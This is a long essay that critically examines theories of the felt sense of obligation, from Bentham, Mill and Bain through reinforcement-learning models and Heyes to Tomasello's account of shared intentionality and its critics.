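The weakest step in Puryear's argument is the claim that only an outside motive can bind. He treats binding a person as equivalent to inducing her to act, which implies that the gunman binds his victim and that the conscript who is safe abroad is not bound. Hart meant these examples to show that obligation is different from inducement. Puryear replies that a person's own reasons can guide the will but cannot constrain it. He imagines that, on his way to teach a class, he meets someone who needs medical attention. If he stops for his own reasons, he says, nothing has constrained him. That may be true, but many people who stopped would say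 afterwards that they had to. They would have felt bound even if nothing had bound their wills, and a theory of the sense of obligation has to explain that feeling.

Schopenhauer himself seems to need more than threats to explain duty. He distinguished obligation, which can rest on force alone, from duty, which a person takes on deliberately, as a servant does. A slave, he wrote, is under an obligation but has no duties, because he has no rights. Threats can't explain why the servant has a duty and the slave doesn't, since the slave faces worse threats. Schopenhauer's answer was that nobody takes on a duty without getting something in return. But a servant who has been paid in advance still owes the work, even if he could safely run off with the money.

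In *Right and Ought*, McGinn defends Schopenhauer by imagining a world whose god has poor moral judgment. The god punishes every lie, although the inhabitants know that some lies are right. McGinn thinks an inhabitant could say that telling the truth would be wrong in some case, but that the god obliges her to do it. He concludes that obligation is tied to commanders and penalties, whereas right and wrong are not. But suppose she lies to protect a friend and accepts the punishment. She might well say she had to lie, in which case she felt bound to do what she expected the god to punish.

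According to a reader's comment below McGinn's essay, the philosopher Derek Parfit had a different explanation. He reportedly thought that the German verb *sollen* misled Schopenhauer because it can express either a command or a judgment about what someone should do. McGinn is unconvinced, because English speakers also use "ought" to make threats and "must" to make moral judgments.

Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, offered a version that covers more of everyday life. In *A Fragment on Government* (1776), he said that a person's duty is whatever he is liable to be punished for not doing. Courts punish breaches of legal duty, and believers expect God to punish breaches of religious duty. Someone who breaches a moral duty suffers from the ill will of the people around him. Bentham noted that people hardly call this punishment, because nobody can say beforehand who will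 inflict it or how severe it will be. His account can explain why the dinner guest waits until everyone has food. If she starts early, her hosts may think less of her and not invite her again.

Bentham's account works less well for duties that nobody else knows about. Suppose a woman promised her dying father, with no one else in the room, to scatter his ashes at sea. If she buried them in the garden instead, nobody would ever know, and unless she is religious, she has no punishment to fear from anyone else. She may still feel bound, so explaining her feeling by a sanction requires one that she can impose on herself.

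### Conscience as an inner penalty

Mill described such a sanction in the third chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861). Conscience, he wrote, is a pain that comes with violating a duty, and in serious cases it makes a well-brought-up person shrink from the act as if it were impossible. Its binding force is a "mass of feeling" that she must break through to do wrong and will probably feel afterwards as remorse. On this account, the daughter does not have to calculate how bad she would feel next week, because she already feels reluctant as she looks for a spade.

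Mill thought the feeling of obligation seems mysterious because it has so many ingredients. He listed sympathy, love, fear, religious feeling, memories of childhood, self-esteem and the wish for other people's esteem. He also thought that conscience is acquired, and that early training backed by outside sanctions can attach it to almost anything, however absurd or harmful.

His friend Alexander Bain, a Scottish philosopher and psychologist, tried to explain how the training works. In *Conscience Is Learned*, an extract from an 1869 textbook, he argues that an act which regularly brings punishment becomes associated with pain, and so with dread. Eventually the dread turns into an aversion to the act itself, which lasts without any thought of punishment. Bain compares this to the love of money in a miser, who first wanted it for what it could buy and now enjoys counting it.

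Bain saw conscience as a person's internal imitation of the government outside her. A small child only links forbidden acts with terror. As she comes to love her parents, she also dreads hurting them, and once she understands what a rule is for, she may dread the harm that breaking it would do. An adult's conscience can combine all three kinds of dread, and Bain thought the last eventually becomes the most important.

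As evidence, Bain pointed to customs that have nothing to do with morality as he understood it. He wrote that people feel worse about breaking a gentleman's code of honour than about breaking a moral law, and that Hindu widows who were prevented from burning themselves with their husbands' bodies often suffered remorse for life. If his reports are accurate, people can feel obliged to do almost anything their society demands. But Bain gave no source for what the widows felt, and the lifelong disgrace they faced would have made them miserable even without remorse. The examples also do not show that punishment produced the feeling of obligation, because the same societies taught people that following these customs was a duty.

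Bain's examples of independent consciences are harder for him to explain. He mentioned vegetarians who feel remorse after eating meat, although nobody punished them for it and most people around them eat it. He suggested that such people borrow the form of duty from society and apply it to their own rules. A burnt child can come to fear all fires because they look alike. Eating meat does not look like stealing or lying, but to the vegetarian it resembles them in being wrong. If her dread spreads from theft to meat because she classes both as wrong, then her understanding of a norm explains the dread, at least in this case.

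The study questions printed with Bain's text quote a more general objection, which the psychologist Solomon Asch raised in 1952. Like Hart's examples of the conscript and the gunman, it relies on the fact that people can feel in the wrong without expecting punishment, or expect punishment without feeling in the wrong. Bain could answer that an aversion can outlast the punishment that caused it, and that the gunman's victim has no such aversion to keeping his wallet.

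A small change to the gunman example makes the objection harder to answer. Suppose an older boy ordered a younger one to stay out of a certain street and beat him whenever he walked down it. Thirty years later the bully is dead, but the younger one, now a man, still feels sick when he turns the corner. As in Bain's account, a command and repeated punishment have produced an aversion that no longer depends on any threat. Yet the man is unlikely to feel that he ought to stay out of the street, because he thinks the bully never had any right to forbid it.

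Mill could exclude this case, because he counted as conscience only a pain that "connects itself with the pure idea of duty", and the man in the street has no such idea. But this answer uses the idea of duty to identify the pain, so the pain cannot be all there is to the sense of duty. Bain could reply instead that the boy neither loved the bully nor came to approve of his order. If approving of the order means thinking that the bully was entitled to give it, the appeal to approval has the same problem as Mill's answer. The appeal to love avoids this problem, and love is also part of Bovet's theory, discussed below.

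Mill also considered a person who decides that her conscience is only a feeling in her own mind and asks why she should obey it. He replied that people who believe in an objective moral law ask the same question, and that only the strength of the feeling restrains them, whatever they believe. But he admitted that feelings created by education alone tend to dissolve when people analyse where they came from. He expected the feeling of duty to last because a natural desire to live in harmony with other people supports it. This suggests why the woman who cannot leave food on her plate might lose her unease after thinking about her parents, while the daughter's promise would go on troubling her.

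### Deserving punishment

In his fifth chapter, Mill turned from what restrains people to what they mean by calling an act wrong. He held that they mean the person who does it "ought to be punished in some way or other", by the law, or failing that by other people's opinion, or failing that by his own conscience. Others may exact a duty from a person, as they exact a debt. This test separates duties from acts that people merely admire. People may think less of a rich man who never gives a large sum to a hospital, without thinking that anyone should make him give it.

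The definition improves on Bentham's in one respect, since it covers the conscript who is safe abroad. But it does so by using the word "ought", which a sanction theory was supposed to explain.

Mill's claim that a wrongdoer ought to be punished could mean that somebody has a moral duty to punish her. By his own definition, anyone who failed in that duty ought to be punished too, and so ought anyone who failed to punish that person, and so on without end. The claim could also mean that punishment would be useful. But Mill said that people can think an act wrong while thinking it unwise to punish it, and a government might find it useful to punish an innocent man as a warning to others. Mill also wrote of what people would wish to see, which suggests that calling an act wrong merely expresses a desire for the agent's punishment. That reading removes the "ought", but the gunman would also like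 to see his victim suffer for refusing.

Mill saw this last difficulty. He traced the sense of justice to an animal desire to hit back, widened by sympathy and intelligence, and he thought this desire has nothing moral in it until people bring it under control. A person's resentment is moral only if she "considers whether an act is blameable" before letting herself feel it, so the idea of blame must come before the moral feeling. Mill again assumed a standard for what people may rightly object to when he said that someone who has to do his duty is not "entitled to complain".

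Bain avoided the circle by leaving out the word "ought". He defined obligatory acts as those that a community enforces by punishment, and took readiness to punish as the sign of moral disapproval. But his definition applies to any enforced order, including a bully's if enough people support him. Mill had kept "ought" so that people could condemn an act even if nobody punished it, or defend an act that everybody punished.

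The circle need not be a problem for Mill's utilitarianism, because he can define wrong acts as those that ought to be punished and then argue that the general happiness settles who ought to be punished. But it does prevent chapter 5 from reducing the sense of obligation to something that involves no norm, because a guilty person who thinks she deserves reproach is already applying a norm to herself.

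### Liking as a source of obligation

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume held that to approve of someone's character is to feel a particular kind of pleasure in considering it. Good wine also gives pleasure, but approval comes from considering a character in general, apart from one's own interests. Hume added that people call themselves obliged to do something when neglecting it would give them the corresponding kind of displeasure.

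Adam Smith held a related view in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He thought that a person judges her own conduct by imagining how a fair and impartial spectator would see it. She approves of it if she can share the spectator's approval, and condemns it if she shares his disapproval. Bain pointed out that a judge in court has a legal code to apply, and asked where the spectator gets his standard. Smith could answer that the spectator doesn't need a code, because he judges by whether he can share the feelings that led the person to act.

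Hume's account can help explain why people do things they dislike. He described a man who feels no gratitude to someone who has helped him. The man may hate himself for this and perform the grateful act anyway from a sense of duty. He gets no pleasure from visiting or writing to thank his helper, but he would like being an ungrateful person even less. Similarly, a woman who has promised to visit a tedious aunt may go because she dislikes thinking of herself as someone who lets people down.

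A person can dislike something about himself without feeling obliged to change it. Hume counted wit and good sense among the qualities that people approve of, and saw no sharp line between them and moral virtues. A man who finds his own conversation dull may dislike it intensely and work hard to improve it, but he does not usually feel obliged to be amusing. If he dislikes breaking promises in a different way, a follower of Hume has to explain the difference without mentioning that promises are binding. Bain likewise observed that people dislike a great deal of conduct that they do not consider a breach of duty, and for that reason he based duty on punishment.

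In 1912 the Swiss psychologist Pierre Bovet proposed that a child comes to feel obliged when someone she respects gives her a standing order, such as "don't tell lies". By respect he meant a mixture of love and fear. In his account the child respects the rule because she respects the parent who laid it down, whereas Kant thought that people respect someone because he exemplifies the moral law. The child psychologist Jean Piaget took up Bovet's account in *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932).

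The mixture of fear and love does explain some cases that neither feeling explains alone. A girl may adore her baby brother without feeling bound by his demands for her toys, and may obey a frightening stranger only until he leaves. When her mother tells her not to lie, she both fears her mother's anger and wants to please her. The man who dreads the street did not love the bully, so Bovet's theory correctly implies that he feels no obligation.

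But children also object to orders from people they love and fear. A boy may look up to his older brother, be rather afraid of him, and hand over his sweets when told to, while protesting that his brother has no right to them. Bovet could say that the boy's respect is too weak to produce obligation. That answer makes the theory impossible to test, though, unless he can measure respect by something other than whether the boy feels obliged.

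Piaget thought that Bovet's account covered only the earlier part of childhood. He questioned Swiss boys about the rules of marbles and found that younger boys tended to regard the rules as sacred and unchangeable, while older ones treated them as agreements that the players could change together. The older boys felt bound by rules that came from their equals, whom they had little reason to fear. Piaget explained this by proposing that fear of a superior gives way to fear of losing the esteem of people one respects. He relied largely on what the boys said about rules, which is better evidence of their ideas than of their feelings.

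Fear of losing esteem is also ambiguous. A boy who moves his marble while nobody is looking may fear that his friends will find out and think him a cheat. Or he may feel that he is a cheat, and that they would be right to despise him if they knew. Expected pain is enough to explain the first fear. In the second case he judges himself by the rule, and the pain seems to follow from that judgment.

### The demanding quality of obligation

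All these theories can explain why someone does something she would rather not do. People have teeth pulled for later comfort and put up with dull evenings for friends they like. But a larger pain or pleasure does not explain why the daughter feels that scattering the ashes is demanded of her, and not just that she would be happier if she did it.

To reduce this demanding quality to expected pain or pleasure, a defender has to identify the feeling without calling it guilt, deserved blame or anything else that contains the idea of a norm. The defender must then show that people have this feeling whenever they feel obliged, and only then. Bain's theory makes this harder in one way, because the aversion he describes no longer involves expecting anything. A defender who says only that past pains *produced* the demanding quality, as in Mill's mental chemistry, is making a claim about causes that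 a Kantian could accept.

Compulsion may be the most promising model for the full reduction. Some people feel they have to wash their hands again, although they know their hands are clean, and they grow increasingly anxious until they do. The "must" they feel is strong and goes against their wishes, and many of them think the washing is senseless. But they need not think that they owe it to anyone, or that anyone could reproach them for stopping. A defender of the reduction would have to show that the daughter's feeling about the ashes is of the same kind, and that her belief that she owes this to her father is not part of it.

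## How reward learning could produce a sense of obligation

Bain thought that punishment can leave behind an aversion that outlasts any expectation of being punished. He did not work out how many punishments this would take, or why the aversion would not fade once they stopped. Reinforcement learning offers an explanation that fits on one line:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

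The value is the learner's stored estimate of how good or bad an action's outcome will be. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the actual outcome and that estimate. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much of the error the learner adds to the estimate. At 0 the estimate never changes, and at 1 the latest outcome replaces it.

Suppose a dog can reach a plate of meat. Eating the meat is worth 0.6 to the dog, a scolding is worth −1, and leaving the meat alone is worth 0. The dog's learning rate is 0.5. For simplicity, the value of the meat stays fixed and the dog learns only about the penalty, which it first estimates at 0. On the first day, the dog eats the meat and its owner scolds it, so the estimated penalty becomes 0 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0) = −0.5. On the second day, eating the meat still has an estimated total value of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1,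 so the dog eats it. Its owner scolds it again, and the estimated penalty becomes −0.5 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.5) = −0.75. On the third day, the total is 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15, so the dog leaves the meat alone.

From then on the estimate stays at −0.75, because the dog can revise it only by taking the meat. A single unpunished meal would halve the estimate to −0.375 and make the meat worth taking again, but the dog never takes it. Avoidance can therefore continue indefinitely after the owner stops scolding. Partly for this reason, engineers often program software agents to try apparently bad actions occasionally.

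The dog also stops holding back if hunger raises the value of the meat to 0.8, because the total is then 0.05. People likewise break promises when they are tempted enough, and many still feel bound while they do it. The dog's learned penalty also remains when the value of the meat outweighs it, so eating the meat does not show that the dog lacks a sense of obligation.

### Cached value and planning

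The stored −0.75 is a cached value, which the dog uses without thinking through what will happen. A planner instead works out the likely outcome each time from a model of the situation, for example that the owner scolds any dog he sees taking food. If the owner goes away for good, the dog with the cached value still leaves the meat alone, while a planner that knows he has gone takes it at once.

This difference depends on how the learner classifies situations. If it has learned a penalty for taking meat while the owner is in the room, it will treat an empty room as a new situation with no penalty and eat as promptly as the planner. The low-ranking macaques that approached females as soon as the dominant male was gone could therefore have been planning, or could have learned separate values for approaching when he was present and when he was absent.

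Bentham treats people as planners, since he makes duty depend on what others are liable to do to them. Cached value fits Bain's account better, and it can explain why someone feels held back when no punishment is coming, as the daughter does when she thinks of burying her father's ashes in the garden.

Cushman (2013) used the distinction to explain why people seem to make moral judgments in two ways, sometimes by an action's expected consequences and sometimes by the kind of action it is. His example of the second is "I must tell George the truth because lying is wrong". A cached value can explain why someone recoils from lying to George without thinking about the consequences. It doesn't explain the words "because lying is wrong", which give a reason. Someone who was beaten for an early lie could recoil just as strongly and have no opinion about whether lying is wrong.

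### Where a norm could enter a decision

In *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, Morris and Cushman (2018) ask which parts of a reinforcement learner's decision a norm could change. The learner has to classify its situation, consider some options, predict what each will lead to, and register some outcomes as rewarding in themselves. It may also have cached values for some of the options. A norm could affect any of these. Morris and Cushman use "obey", "follow" and "comply with" interchangeably, so their framework covers compliance from any motive and leaves open which of these routes resembles obligation.

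A norm may change only what the learner predicts. For example, a driver who notices a speed camera slows down because she now expects a fine if she speeds. This is the gunman's case, and it resembles obligation least, because her caution disappears as soon as she learns that the camera is broken.

A norm may also change what the learner finds rewarding. Economists have proposed that people get a "warm glow" from giving, or that they dislike unequal shares even when they gain from them. Mill's pain of conscience would affect decisions in the same way, as a negative reward. But intrinsic reward covers far more than obligation, since someone may enjoy a tidy desk for its own sake without thinking that she owes it to anybody.

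Cached value accounts better for the feeling of being held back. In a 2012 experiment by Cushman and three colleagues, which Morris and Cushman cite, volunteers mimicked violent acts, such as hitting a fake leg with a hammer. Their blood vessels constricted, a sign of stress, more than those of volunteers who only watched. They knew that nobody would be hurt, so a forecast of harm is unlikely to explain the result. An aversion to the action itself, left over from a lifetime of learning not to hit people, explains it well. It is less clear that the volunteers felt they *ought* not to hit the leg, since the experimenter had asked them to and they had no victim to wrong.

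Some norms may work before people weigh their options, by keeping an option from coming to mind. An honest shopper at the till does not usually consider stealing the next customer's purse. Phillips and Cushman (2017) found that people who had to answer quickly were more likely to call immoral acts impossible. Mill similarly remarked that a well-brought-up person shrinks from some acts as if she could not do them. Keeping an option out of mind explains very reliable compliance, but not the feeling of obligation, which people notice mostly when they are tempted. The shopper feels no pressure to leave the purse alone because she never thought of taking it.

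How a learner classifies its situation may matter most for the dispute about understanding. A newcomer to a bakery may see some people standing about, while a regular sees a queue and goes to the end of it. Seeing a queue includes seeing who is entitled to go next. If norms work by changing how people classify situations, then reward learning may supply the motive, but it works from a description of the situation that already includes the norm. Bain's vegetarian may be an example of this.

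Morris and Cushman add that fewer kinds of experience can change cached values and intrinsic rewards than can change predictions. The driver's prediction changes as soon as she is told that the camera is broken, but the woman who cannot leave food on her plate may feel as uneasy as before when told that nobody will mind. Cached values and intrinsic rewards are therefore both plausible sources of feelings that persist after a person has rejected the rule behind them.

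The evidence that norms act through cached values is still indirect. Some experimenters have given people very little time to choose in economic games, assuming that hurried people plan less. People under time pressure often cooperate more, but the results for generosity are mixed. Morris and Cushman point out that hurried people may be kinder rather than more obedient to norms. To test this, experimenters would also have to vary whether a norm is present, and Morris and Cushman found that they often had not.

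### What a young child can learn from reward

Heyes gives a fuller account of how such learning might work in childhood. She argues against nativists, who think people inherit psychological mechanisms that evolved specifically for handling norms. She defines normative behaviour as compliance, enforcement and commentary (saying what people ought or ought not to do). In early childhood, she argues, compliance and enforcement depend entirely on implicit processes, which are fast, automatic and common to many species. Toddlers learn that giving brings hugs in the same way they learn that reaching brings toys. They can also learn it by watching another child give something and get a hug.

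Heyes gives the example of a Victorian child who stands up when an adult enters the room. At first he stands for the smiles and attention this brings. After enough repetition he may stand by reflex, and would find it hard to stop if told to. Or the sensation of rising may become rewarding, because it has so often come just before a smile. Heyes says the child then enjoys standing for its own sake. This answers nativists who treat intrinsic motivation as a sign of a special inherited mechanism, but it does not amount to obligation. Enjoying standing up is more like enjoying dancing than like feeling that one must stand. A child who had been punished for staying seated would come closer to a sense of obligation, since he would feel uneasy in his chair.

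Heyes sums up this stage by saying that implicit normativity "does not have rules on the inside". An observer can describe the boy's behaviour with the rule that children stand when an adult enters, but the boy's mind need not contain that rule.

Brain imaging supports part of the account. When people rate the attractiveness of faces and then learn that others agreed with them, their brains respond much as they do to food or money, and disagreement activates areas that process punishment. But preferring the popular face is not a duty. Heyes replies that children and adults often fail to separate what is common from what is right. For instance, after hearing that a group usually listens to one kind of music, children aged 4 to 13 disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and some said that this was "not allowed". That is good evidence that people infer what is right from what is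 common, though the children who said "not allowed" were already using the idea of a rule.

Another result she cites fits reward learning better. People give more in economic games if they have lived or played under institutions that effectively punish stinginess, but they do not become more likely to punish players who give too little. If the institutions had convinced them that giving is right, one would expect both giving and punishing to increase. Reward and punishment seem to have taught them to give without instilling a general belief that giving is right.

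Explicit processes become more influential in middle childhood. They are slower and more deliberate, and they begin when a child represents what other people expect as well as what they do. A child who shared her toys because sharing made people smile now understands that they smile because they expected her to share. Heyes thinks children build this way of thinking out of general abilities to reason and to understand minds, and learn how to do so from other people. Early training leaves a child with feelings that are only good or bad, and explicit thought turns them into emotions such as guilt and shame. She can use a rule about helping to explain why she sometimes helps when she does not want to, and why she feels uneasy when she does not help.

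In Heyes's theory, reward learning works with other implicit processes, such as a liking for the familiar, to produce all of a young child's compliance and enforcement, and it continues to influence adults. A child without these early behaviours would struggle to learn what others expect, because their expectations would explain little in her own life. But reward learning does not by itself produce commentary, deontic reasoning (reasoning about what is required, allowed or forbidden) or guilt. Since guilt is part of what people usually mean by a sense of obligation, the theory does not support the claim that reward alone can produce that sense in full.

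Her evidence suggests, but does not prove, that children learn the explicit part from others. Children whose parents use more auxiliary verbs such as "must" and "should" also use more of them, and the quality of 10- to 15-year-olds' conversations with parents and friends predicts how their moral reasoning develops. But both findings are correlations. Talkative parents may pass on genes that make their children talkative, and tests of moral reasoning partly measure verbal skill.

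Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews agree with most of this but object to Heyes's attempt to define normative behaviour without rules. They argue that compliance and enforcement always involve a rule. They propose treating rules as rough descriptions that researchers use to pick out patterns of social behaviour, without assuming that anything in people's heads resembles them. Their own definition of a norm, the one that may include the marching crickets, therefore applies to communities. Their objection leaves Heyes's account of learning intact, but it means that someone who calls a toddler's sharing "compliance" has compared her behaviour with a rule. This is not evidence that the toddler has made that comparison herself.

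### Feelings as estimates of social payoffs

Rotella and colleagues divide a person's willingness to help someone into parts, some of which the feeling of obligation might estimate. Kinship (k) and a stake in the other person's welfare (i) make her willing to help even without obligation. Reciprocal demands (d), the signal that helping sends to others (s) and further social expectations (e) add to this willingness. In the simplest version, her total willingness is k + i + d + s + e, and her obligation is d + s + e.

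Suppose a woman's sister asks for help moving house, which would take up a weekend the woman values at 6. Affection adds 3 to her willingness to help and her stake in her sister's welfare adds 1, so with only these she would stay at home. But her sister helped her move last year (2), their parents will hear about it (1), and the family expects sisters to help each other (1). These bring the total to 8, so she goes. Her obligation is 4, the part of her willingness that comes from social consequences. Rotella and colleagues also allow the parts to interact, in which case obligation is the difference between her willingness with and without the social terms.

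The formula plausibly explains the feeling "I don't want to, but I have to". It also explains why a diet can start to feel obligatory once other people know about it, since giving up would make the dieter look unreliable. But the formula is too broad. It would count a student as obligated to drink if he does so because his friends will sneer if he doesn't. He is responding to their expectations and to the consequences of disappointing them, but he may think that he ought to stay sober.

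Like Bentham's account, the formula has trouble explaining duties that nobody else knows about. Rotella and colleagues predict that feelings of obligation are unlikely without some concern for reputation, whether the risk to it is real or only perceived. The daughter alone with the ashes seems to have no such concern. They could reply that their theory describes what the feeling is for, and that people need not be aware of the calculation. She might have a cached value for breaking promises, learned when people did find out, that still affects her when nobody will. That is plausible, but her feeling would then reflect past social consequences rather than an estimate of the ones she faces now. A feeling can also protect a person's reputation without being an estimate of it, just as hunger helps keep people alive without being an estimate of their chances of survival.

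Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety and theories of the brain, explains the force of "should" differently. He uses "valence" for a signal in the brain that makes a thought more or less compelling. A thought with positive valence tends to persist and lead to action, while one with negative valence tends to give way to another thought. Ideas acquire valence through learning, partly from other ideas that occur with them. On this account, the woman with the tedious aunt can dislike the thought of the evening and still be moved by "I should go", because the thought of herself as someone who visits has acquired positive valence.

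This improves on the dog's cached value in one respect, because the value belongs to a thought with content. Someone can find the thought "he trusted me to do it" painful. But valence still does not distinguish obligation from other appealing ideas. Hume's account had the same difficulty with the man who wants to be less dull.

### Whether an aversion has the right content

The main objection to all these accounts is that a learned value measures only how good or bad something is. If the plate of meat had given the dog two electric shocks, each as unpleasant as a scolding, the dog would have learned the same value, −0.75, even though only the scoldings had anything to do with a rule. In Joyce's terms, that value might explain an inhibition but not a prohibition, because it does not represent the act as forbidden.

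A learning theorist can answer that the learned value works together with representations of the social situation. *Two Neurocomputational Building Blocks of Social Norm Compliance* (Colombo 2013) argues that two brain systems can together produce compliance. One is a reinforcement learner, and the other is Bayesian, meaning that it revises its estimates by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. The Bayesian system supplies the social representations that the reinforcement learner uses. The learned value could therefore be attached to "taking what someone is saving for later", whereas the dog's is attached only to meat on a plate. This gives the feeling more content, but understanding that someone is saving the food is still not the same as thinking that one must leave it.

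The objection also doesn't show that obligation needs a special kind of motive. Kelly, in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, thinks there is a powerful case that human minds have a system dedicated to norms, but sees no convincing case that any motivation is unique to that system. If he is right, the motivation a person feels when she thinks she must keep a promise may be the same one that keeps her away from a hot stove, and the two cases would differ in what she thinks.

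Heyes can account for the missing thought because she, like Sellars, holds that children also learn explicit rules. Once the child who is uneasy about her brother's toy has learned to apply "you mustn't" to herself, her unease is about breaking a rule, and she can recognise it as guilt. No step requires a special inherited mechanism for norms.

This is a good reply to the view that learning could not produce a grasp of norms, but it does not support the claim that obligation is only learned aversion. It also uses "learned" in a broader sense. The dog learned from outcomes, but the child also learns from explanations and arguments, which she has to understand first.

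The child could have the aversion and know the rule and still lack a sense of obligation. The man who still dreads the bully's street has the aversion and remembers the order, but he thinks the bully had no right to give it. The child, unlike him, believes that "you mustn't" is true of her. Praise and scolding may well have helped her come to believe this, but the update rule alone would explain his dread and her unease equally well.

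## Obligation without a stated rule

The child who believes that "you mustn't" is true of her has a sense of obligation that the man who dreads the bully's street lacks. Several philosophers and psychologists think a person can have this sense before she can state a rule. Tomasello traces it to doing things together with other people. Other accounts describe it as a feeling that an action fits, as pressure to do what people expect, or as the product of an inherited mechanism that stores rules outside awareness. On most of these accounts, a sense of obligation requires more than a stored estimate of reward but less than the reflection that Korsgaard requires.

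### Partners who form a "we"

Tomasello wants to explain two features of obligation. One is its demanding force. He writes that most basic motives are carrots, while obligation is a stick. The other is its connection with agreements. When someone breaks a promise, the other person protests, and the one who broke it apologises or makes an excuse. The philosopher Stephen Darwall had already linked the two features. If a woman has promised to drive her friend to hospital, the friend has a right to expect the lift, and Darwall thinks the woman feels bound because she recognises that her friend could legitimately complain. Tomasello accepts this but thinks it leaves out the psychology, namely why people care about complaints and what it takes to recognise one as legitimate.

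His explanation starts with joint activity. Suppose two children are carrying a bench across a playground, with a shared goal and each knowing that she depends on the other. Tomasello thinks a child learns from such activities that both partners produce the result, that they could swap roles, and that the standards of a role apply to whoever fills it. Whoever takes the back end, for example, has to keep it off the ground. The child comes to see her partner as someone like herself, who deserves the same treatment. If she drops her end and her partner objects, she hears an appeal to a standard they share and not just annoyance, because she agreed to carry the bench. Tomasello describes this as a "we" that regulates "you" and "me". He thinks the feeling of obligation is the pressure from this "we" once the child has internalised it.

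He also explains how the process might have evolved. He supposes that at some point early humans could get enough food only by collaborating, so anyone the others rejected as a partner died. People therefore had reason to choose good partners and to improve the ones they had. Animals that try to improve a partner usually punish it. Humans also protest, which gives a bad partner the chance to do better of her own accord before the others abandon her.

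The second step extends the "we" from a partner to a whole group. Tomasello regards a culture as one large collaboration in which everyone has at least the role of member. From about their third birthday, children begin to identify with their group and to treat its norms as "ours". Tomasello thinks this identification makes a child feel like a co-author of norms she had no part in making. Any member can then speak for the group, and the norm seems to hold for everybody. On this account, the dinner guest waits to eat because that is how "we" behave at table, even if she never promised her hosts anything.

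### Children and chimpanzees as partners

Much of Tomasello's evidence comes from comparisons between young children who are working with a partner and children who are not. In a 2009 experiment by Gräfenhain and colleagues, an adult proposed playing a game together and the child agreed, but then left for a more attractive game. When they left, most three-year-olds asked permission, apologised, said they were going, or hesitated and looked anxiously at the adult. Two-year-olds did not do this, and neither did three-year-olds who had been playing with the adult without any agreement. In a 2019 experiment by Kachel and Tomasello, three-year-olds who had agreed to do something together were more likely than children playing side by side to turn down a bribe that would have benefited only one of them.

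Collaboration also changes how children share. When three-year-olds are free to give as much as they like, they give another child about one item in four. Hamann and colleagues (2011) had pairs of three-year-olds work together to pull in rewards, and arranged for one child to get more by luck. About three-quarters of the time, the lucky child handed over enough to make the shares equal. Children who had not worked together almost never did this. In a similar experiment, chimpanzees let another chimpanzee take food equally often whether or not the two had worked together.

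Tomasello argues that collaboration does more than make children fonder of their partners. A fond child might give away more than half, but these children gave only enough to make the shares equal. In another study (Corbit et al., 2017), children who had collaborated readily accepted equal divisions, but not divisions that favoured either their partner or themselves. Five-year-olds were even content with a smaller share if everyone had agreed beforehand on a fair procedure, such as rolling a die.

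These experiments show clearly that children treat partners differently from bystanders, but they are weaker evidence of why. By the age of three, a child has received a lot of praise for sharing and apologizing, and may have received more when she and another child had agreed to play together. A reward learner could attach a value to "dividing equally what we got together" and behave in the same way. The comparison with chimpanzees does not rule this out, because chimpanzees do not grow up among adults who praise fair shares. Tomasello replies to a similar point by citing apes that people raised and often played with. Because even these apes do not collaborate as children do, he concludes that children's learning depends on an inherited capacity that matures. He accepts that reward may play a part, but does not think that reward alone could teach a chimpanzee to act as a partner.

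The evidence for the second step has the same strengths and limits. Children aged four or five who put on a green T-shirt and are told they belong to the green group will stay with that group even when leaving would let them win a game. Five-year-olds try to make amends to the victim when a member of their group does something mean, but not when an outsider does. Rhodes (2012) told children aged three and four about two invented groups, the flurps and the zazes. The children expected members not to harm one another and were less troubled by harm to outsiders, but they did not expect members to help one another more than outsiders. Tomasello takes this difference to show that children are thinking about obligations and not just niceness. However, the children were predicting what flurps would do, and may not have felt any obligation themselves.

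Almost all the detailed evidence on early childhood comes from Western societies, as Tomasello acknowledges, and the way agreements bind people varies across cultures. In *The sense of obligation is culturally modulated*, Bender (2020) describes a study of conditional promises ("if you do this for me, I'll do that for you") in Germany, China and Tonga. In Tonga, such a promise put pressure on the listener to do the favour, while the speaker was less obliged to return it. How demanding an obligation feels may also vary. Buchtel (2020) reports in *The joy of obligation* that people from Confucian cultures are more likely than Westerners to associate an obligation to help with positive emotions, though Canadians of European descent do so too. People can evidently feel obliged and glad at once, so "I don't want to, but I have to" may describe only the cases where obligation is easiest to notice.

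### Whether cooperation can explain obligation

The philosopher Michael Bratman, whose theory of joint action Tomasello draws on, thinks Tomasello's explanation leaves out a step. In *Tomasello on "we" and the sense of obligation*, Bratman (2020) imagines a child and an adult playing with a ball. The child intends that they play together, sees that this requires giving the adult the ball, and gives it to him. The shared goal regulates what she does, yet she need not think that she owes the adult the ball, any more than someone who wants an apple owes it to the tree to climb. Bratman distinguishes a weak "we", which involves only reasoning about means to a shared end, from a strong "we" that includes obligation. He thinks an exchange of assurances ("Shall we?" "OK") turns the weak "we" into the strong one. But people can exchange assurances without doing anything together, as when both are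 lying, so collaboration may not be the crucial ingredient.

Philip Pettit argued that Tomasello faces the same difficulty with either of two definitions of joint action. If Tomasello defines it without obligation, as Bratman does, he leaves unexplained how obligation arises. If he defines it as a joint commitment, which already binds the partners, he assumes what he set out to explain.

Tomasello replies that commitment comes in degrees. In an experiment by Siposova and colleagues (2018), a child and an adult were each collecting small rewards when a large one appeared that they could get only together. In one condition, the adult silently looked with excitement at the child and then at the reward. The children went for the large reward, and if the adult then slacked off, they often told her off. So partners may become committed when both know they are relying on each other, and an explicit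 "let's" may strengthen that commitment. This makes it plausible that obligation can arise without a promise, but it is a weaker answer to Pettit. A weak commitment is still a commitment, and Tomasello has to explain how the first slight obligation differs from a strong wish that the partner will help.

### Resistance and affection

Bratman and Pettit ask how a "we" can oblige anyone, but Killen and Dahl point out that people often feel obliged to oppose a group they belong to. They report that by about age three, children distinguish concerns about welfare, rights and fairness from what an authority commands or a group agrees on. Young children argue with parents and siblings about who owns a toy and whether it is all right to hit back. They also reject norms that would harm others or deny others what they deserve, although they know that a group may exclude them for resisting. If obligation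 were pressure from the group, a girl who refused to join her friends in tormenting a classmate would be resisting an obligation, yet she may feel that she has to refuse.

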